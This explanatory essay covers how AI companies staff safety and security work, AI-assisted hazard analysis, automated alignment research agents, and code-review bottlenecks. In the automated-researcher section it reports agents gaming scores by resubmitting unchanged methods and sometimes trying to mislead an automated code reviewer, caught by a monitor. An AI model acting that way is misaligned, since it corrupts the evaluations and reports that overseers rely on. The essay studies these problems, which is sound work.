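Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy before it knew of any of these incidents. The effort began in early April 2026, when the security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Its latest model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using far more autonomous agents. Anthropic prioritised the work over research where necessary, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

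In March, Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, a figure that was meant to include security work. A few weeks later, Anthropic was adding more people than that to security, reliability and privacy. These categories don't exactly match Glass.ai's, but the March count could have been badly out of date by May.

Anthropic says little about how it prepared these engineers. It set strict exit criteria for the state of the work, which each team had to meet before returning to its previous job. It mentions no entry criteria, such as a course, a test or a period under supervision, and doesn't say how many experienced security staff were available to guide the newcomers. It may have trained, tested and supervised them without publishing the details.

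The engineers probably needed less preparation for some tasks than others. Much of the programme consisted of changes such as retiring old configurations, removing unnecessary access to sensitive systems and making internal services verify each other's identity. The engineers who built a service may be the best people to make these changes, because they know what will break. Designing an isolated environment for a model that is good at hacking is much further from ordinary product work and would require stronger evidence of competence. Anthropic has not said who did which task.

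If the company had followed British rail practice, it would have assessed each engineer for a defined set of tasks, authorised them to do those, and had someone competent supervise their other work. Doing this for 150 people at once could have taken up most of the security team's time. Even if 30 experienced security engineers each supervised five newcomers for only two hours a week per person, they would lose a quarter of a 40-hour week, or the equivalent of more than seven full-time specialists, in the middle of an urgent programme. A company in a hurry would be tempted to skip this, and it might be right to do so for simple changes that a specialist reviews afterwards.

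The programme also had a gap that extra people did not close. Anthropic says the work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the three incidents happened. Many people at the company were improving its defences in the same months, but apparently nobody was responsible for checking that a partner's test machines were offline. A list of safety-critical tasks, like the one a rail company must draw up before setting competence requirements, might have revealed the gap.

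OpenAI also moved people to security, safety and alignment after the Hugging Face intrusion, while some of its training was paused. In its summary, the company did not say how many people it moved or what preparation they had. At Anthropic, most teams had met their exit criteria by early summer and could return to their previous work. The company discovered the three incidents in late July, and by the end of August it considered better cybersecurity even more urgent than it had in April.

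## Using AI systems to do the work of scarce specialists

An AI company can give safety work to its own models instead of moving engineers from other teams. A model can start immediately and run in hundreds of copies, so this could relieve a shortage much faster than training people. But someone still has to notice what the models miss, and that requires the specialists who are in short supply.

### How AI output can narrow a specialist's thinking

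Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, offers a mathematical model of what happens when safety engineers use AI to search for hazards. It divides their competence into five dimensions:

- domain knowledge, such as the physics of the system and how failures spread through it
- standards expertise
- operational experience of how systems really fail, gained from repairs and incident investigations
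- contextual understanding of why the same fault matters more in one place than another
- judgement about how likely and how serious a risk is, developed by comparing past predictions with what happened

Few people are strong in all five dimensions, so good teams combine different specialists. Siddique thinks language models are best at work that depends on standards and documentation. The last three dimensions come from long experience of consequences, and it is unclear whether AI can acquire them.

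Testing an AI on this work is also hard. A robot's unexpected arm movement might be a minor hazard in a supervised factory but a critical one in the home of somebody with dementia. Nobody can confirm that a list of hazards is complete before the product is in use, and experienced engineers can reasonably analyse the same system differently.

The "competence shadow" is the narrowing of human reasoning that an AI's analysis causes. Suppose an engineer reviews an AI-written list of hazards for a robot that cares for elderly people at home. The list covers mechanical failures and collisions, so she thinks of more of those and overlooks the ways a confused user might misunderstand the robot (scope framing). She spends most of her time checking the listed hazards, because she can finish that task, and little time looking for missing ones (attention allocation bias). When she thinks of a hazard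 the AI left out, she doubts herself and may drop it (confidence asymmetry). Her manager has also given her less time for the review, having seen the AI produce its list in minutes (time compression).

### Four ways to divide the work

The strength of these effects depends on who works first and who sees whose work. The model compares four arrangements with an engineer working without AI, who finds 85 per cent of the hazards. The AI alone finds 65 per cent.

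| Arrangement | Who does what | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The AI writes the analysis and a person reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Three people and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | People find the hazards; the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | A person does the analysis first, then asks the AI what is missing | 90% |

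In the first row, the AI finds 65 of every 100 hazards. Of the 35 it misses, the engineer would have found about 30 by herself. But Siddique assumes that scope framing leaves her 80 per cent of her ability to find them, attention bias leaves 30 per cent of that, self-doubt 70 per cent of what remains, and the shorter schedule 60 per cent of that. Together these leave about a tenth of her ability, so she finds three of the 35. The total share of hazards found is *a* + (1 − *a*)*sh*, where *a* is the AI's share, *h* is the engineer's share and *s* is the fraction of her ability that remains, which here is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1008 × 0.85 = 0.68.

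The arrangement matches the unaided engineer only if *a* is at least *h*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *sh*), which is 0.84 here. The paper gives 0.74, but an AI at that level would bring the total to only 76 per cent. Alternatively, if the AI stayed at 65 per cent, the engineer would have to keep about two thirds of her ability to find what the AI missed.

These results follow from the assumptions, but nobody has measured the assumed values. Siddique calls them illustrative and asks for experiments to measure them. The paper cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance made performance 19 percentage points worse on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. It also cites a study that tested four language models on a standard hazard analysis for process plants and found that only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. These findings make some harm from AI assistance plausible, but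 they don't show that a reviewer loses nine tenths of her ability.

The ranking of the other arrangements is also less helpful to a company short of specialists than it looks. Independent analysis reaches 88 per cent with three human analysts, but the same formula gives 84 per cent with only one. Three people without any AI would still reach 88 per cent, so almost all of the benefit comes from having more people.

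Human-initiated exploration needs only one specialist, but the 90 per cent figure depends on her having as much time as before. If her ability falls in proportion to her time, as the model assumes elsewhere, cutting the time she spends on her own analysis by more than about 8 per cent would cancel the gain. Human-initiated exploration could therefore improve the analysis, but it would not free her for other work. Tool augmentation could free some of her time, because she would no longer have to fill in templates.

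### Automated alignment researchers

Some safety work is easier to score than hazard analysis. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix in other models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests that get past a model's safeguards).

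Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks (standard tests). It could then try again, using the other agents' results as well as its own. A method didn't count if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

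For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This comparison favours the agents. The humans submitted one idea without seeing any scores, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues accept both points and do not treat the comparison as direct. They add that researchers at frontier companies might have produced stronger ideas.

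A second, fairer comparison set 30 new runs that started from the human ideas against 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores, so the human ideas gave no clear advantage on these problems. The agents were also much cheaper to run, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost $128, not counting the computing power for training, and one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

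People still had to choose the failures and make sure the benchmarks measured them. A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so the agents can't work on it. The agents also need supervision, since a monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in some it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its code.

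### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the same model on work that had no score to improve. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent for six days, with $3,000 to spend on running the model and more for experiments. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

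They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all of the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of hours of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors'. But the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data, gave up on the ambitious ones within hours and wrote up weak negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

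The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of starting again.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures. More capable models already exist, and the team plans to test some of them.

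The two studies are consistent. In the Anthropic experiment, people had already reduced the problem to a score, but in the other study the agents had to judge for themselves whether they had answered the question. A safety team could therefore use agents to try hundreds of training methods and would need fewer people for that work, but it would still need people who can decide what to measure and recognise a bad answer.

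### More to check, and fewer people checking it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a business software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) each engineer completed. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

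The researchers compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI. To account for company-wide trends, they also tracked colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Average output rose from 21 pull requests a month to 44. In the researchers' main estimate, AI use increased output by about 46 per cent. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

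The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold but its reviewers only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. If these shares cover the same periods as the growth in pull requests, the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 / 11).

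About half of all changes received human approval without a comment, both before and after. Such an approval might follow an hour of careful reading or none, but either way it would satisfy a rule that a qualified person must approve every change. These approvals could therefore hide a relaxation of the rule in practice.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. This is mildly reassuring, but people reverse a change only if they notice something wrong with it. An open connection in a test environment could go unnoticed for months, as one did at Anthropic. The company in the study makes ordinary business software, so its tolerance for unreviewed code is weak evidence of what would be safe in a system for containing AI models.

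AI developers' public code shows some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many coding agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. The companies may review their internal code more carefully.

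Having more AI work to check is a bigger problem when people are not good at checking it. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. Participants could use ChatGPT on four mathematical problems. The share of correct answers fell from 95 per cent on the simplest problem to 48 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest problem, participants' belief in their solutions exceeded their accuracy by 35 percentage points.

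This is weak evidence about specialists. The three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, all volunteers from one campus, and there was no comparison group without AI. Hümmer and colleagues asked participants whether they could prove an answer correct but did not test whether they could find an error in one.

### The case for handing over more of the work

AI systems may soon be good enough to make many of these problems less important. In a survey that Kirgis and colleagues ran before their experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. That expectation was wrong, and expectations about research judgement could be wrong too. In the hazard model, even the worst arrangement would do better than an unaided engineer if the AI found more than 84 per cent of the hazards.

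There is already some evidence that a model can help align a more capable one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet was also creating data to raise the score on the same kind of audit, so the result might not hold for behaviour the audit doesn't cover.

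The right comparison also depends on who is available. An employer with a good engineer should ask whether AI improves or worsens her work. An employer without one might have to choose between an AI that finds 65 of 100 hazards and no analysis. The AI is the better choice, provided the employer remembers that it missed 35 hazards and doesn't go ahead with a dangerous project that could have waited.

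AI is also easier to test thoroughly than a person. The hypothetical approver of test environments had to find about 60 planted leaks without a miss to make a 5 per cent miss rate unlikely. Doing the same for a 0.1 per cent miss rate would take about 3,000 planted leaks. No employee would complete a test that long, but a model could do so cheaply, and the developer could repeat the test whenever it updated the model.

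Even where somebody can plant realistic faults, copies of one model tend to miss the same things. Ten human reviewers with different backgrounds might catch a leak that ten copies all overlook. A model might also detect test conditions and behave differently on real cases. A developer could reduce the first risk by using models from different companies, and could reduce both risks by having a specialist examine a random sample of real cases.

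### What a credential certifies when AI did the thinking

If an engineer signs an analysis that came mostly from an AI, it is unclear what the public can infer from her licence. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that licences certify human judgement, while AI can now cheaply produce judgement that looks competent. The law still requires a licensed doctor to prescribe a drug, but licensing rules provide no way to describe the doctor's contribution if a model suggested the diagnosis.

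Lovén suggests three alternatives. A narrower credential could cover one way of working with AI, much as a pilot needs a separate rating for some types of aircraft. Another credential could make its holder strictly liable for any AI output she signs. Or an auditor could certify the whole workflow instead of the person. Lovén's article is an opinion piece without data, so it can't show which would work best.

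The narrower credential seems the most useful for the person who approves test environments. Suppose she passed her test by searching for leaks herself and now relies on an AI scanner. Her result is poor evidence that she can do her new job, which is mostly to notice what the scanner misses. The developer could retest her with the scanner, using some leaks it is known to overlook, and make her authorisation expire whenever the scanner is changed. Strict liability would give her a reason to be careful but would not make her better at finding leaks.

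Siddique also wants assessors to ask which arrangement the engineers used for each task, whether the AI was good enough for it, and which findings came from the AI. Two hazard lists can look identical even if one took a team several weeks and the other is a lightly edited AI draft.

Standards bodies have only begun to deal with this. A draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, appeared in April 2026. The draft adds guidance on using AI tools to write code, tests and documents, according to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a catalogue page with extracts from the text. The amendment advises developers to record the versions of the models and data that a tool relies on, and to consider keeping local copies so they can reproduce its results.

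iTeh Standards lists competency among the topics of the guidance, along with checking the tools' output and keeping roles independent. But the amendment introduces no new technical requirements, and the guidance is only informative. It therefore seems unlikely to create a new competence requirement for engineers who use AI tools, though the existing requirements of the standard will still apply to them.

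### How juniors would learn

People usually learn to check work by doing it first. A junior who has built fifty training tasks for AI models, and seen a few of them teach a model to cheat, knows what to look for when reviewing the next one. If AI agents build all the tasks, she may have to review them without that experience. Railway maintainers have a similar problem when they lose practice on equipment that rarely needs attention.

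There is little direct evidence on how serious this loss will be. He and colleagues cite research in which it was still mainly experienced developers who could evaluate and correct AI-written code, and access to AI widened the gap between them and less experienced developers. They also cite studies of writing and customer support in which less experienced workers gained the most from AI. These findings are compatible, because AI can help beginners produce better work without teaching them to judge it.

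The effect on the supply of specialists would take years to appear. Suppose again that a field has 100 senior people and a tenth of them leave each year, but employers stop training juniors because AI does their work. In the first year employers look more efficient, since their seniors no longer spend time on supervision. After five years only 59 seniors are left. If AI has learned to do the seniors' checking by then, the decision may turn out well. If it hasn't, replacing the seniors who left will take as long as it did before AI.

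AI could also help train specialists faster. A developer could have a model generate hundreds of test environments with known leaks, so that a junior sees more faults in a month than she otherwise would in years. She could analyse each one before looking at the AI's answer. This would give her practice with faults somebody has already thought of, but she would still need supervised work on real systems to learn how people and machines fail in unexpected ways.

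Employers would have to reserve some of that real work for juniors even though an AI could do it faster. A company that expects to hire its senior staff from competitors has little reason to pay for this, and if every company expects the same, nobody will train juniors.
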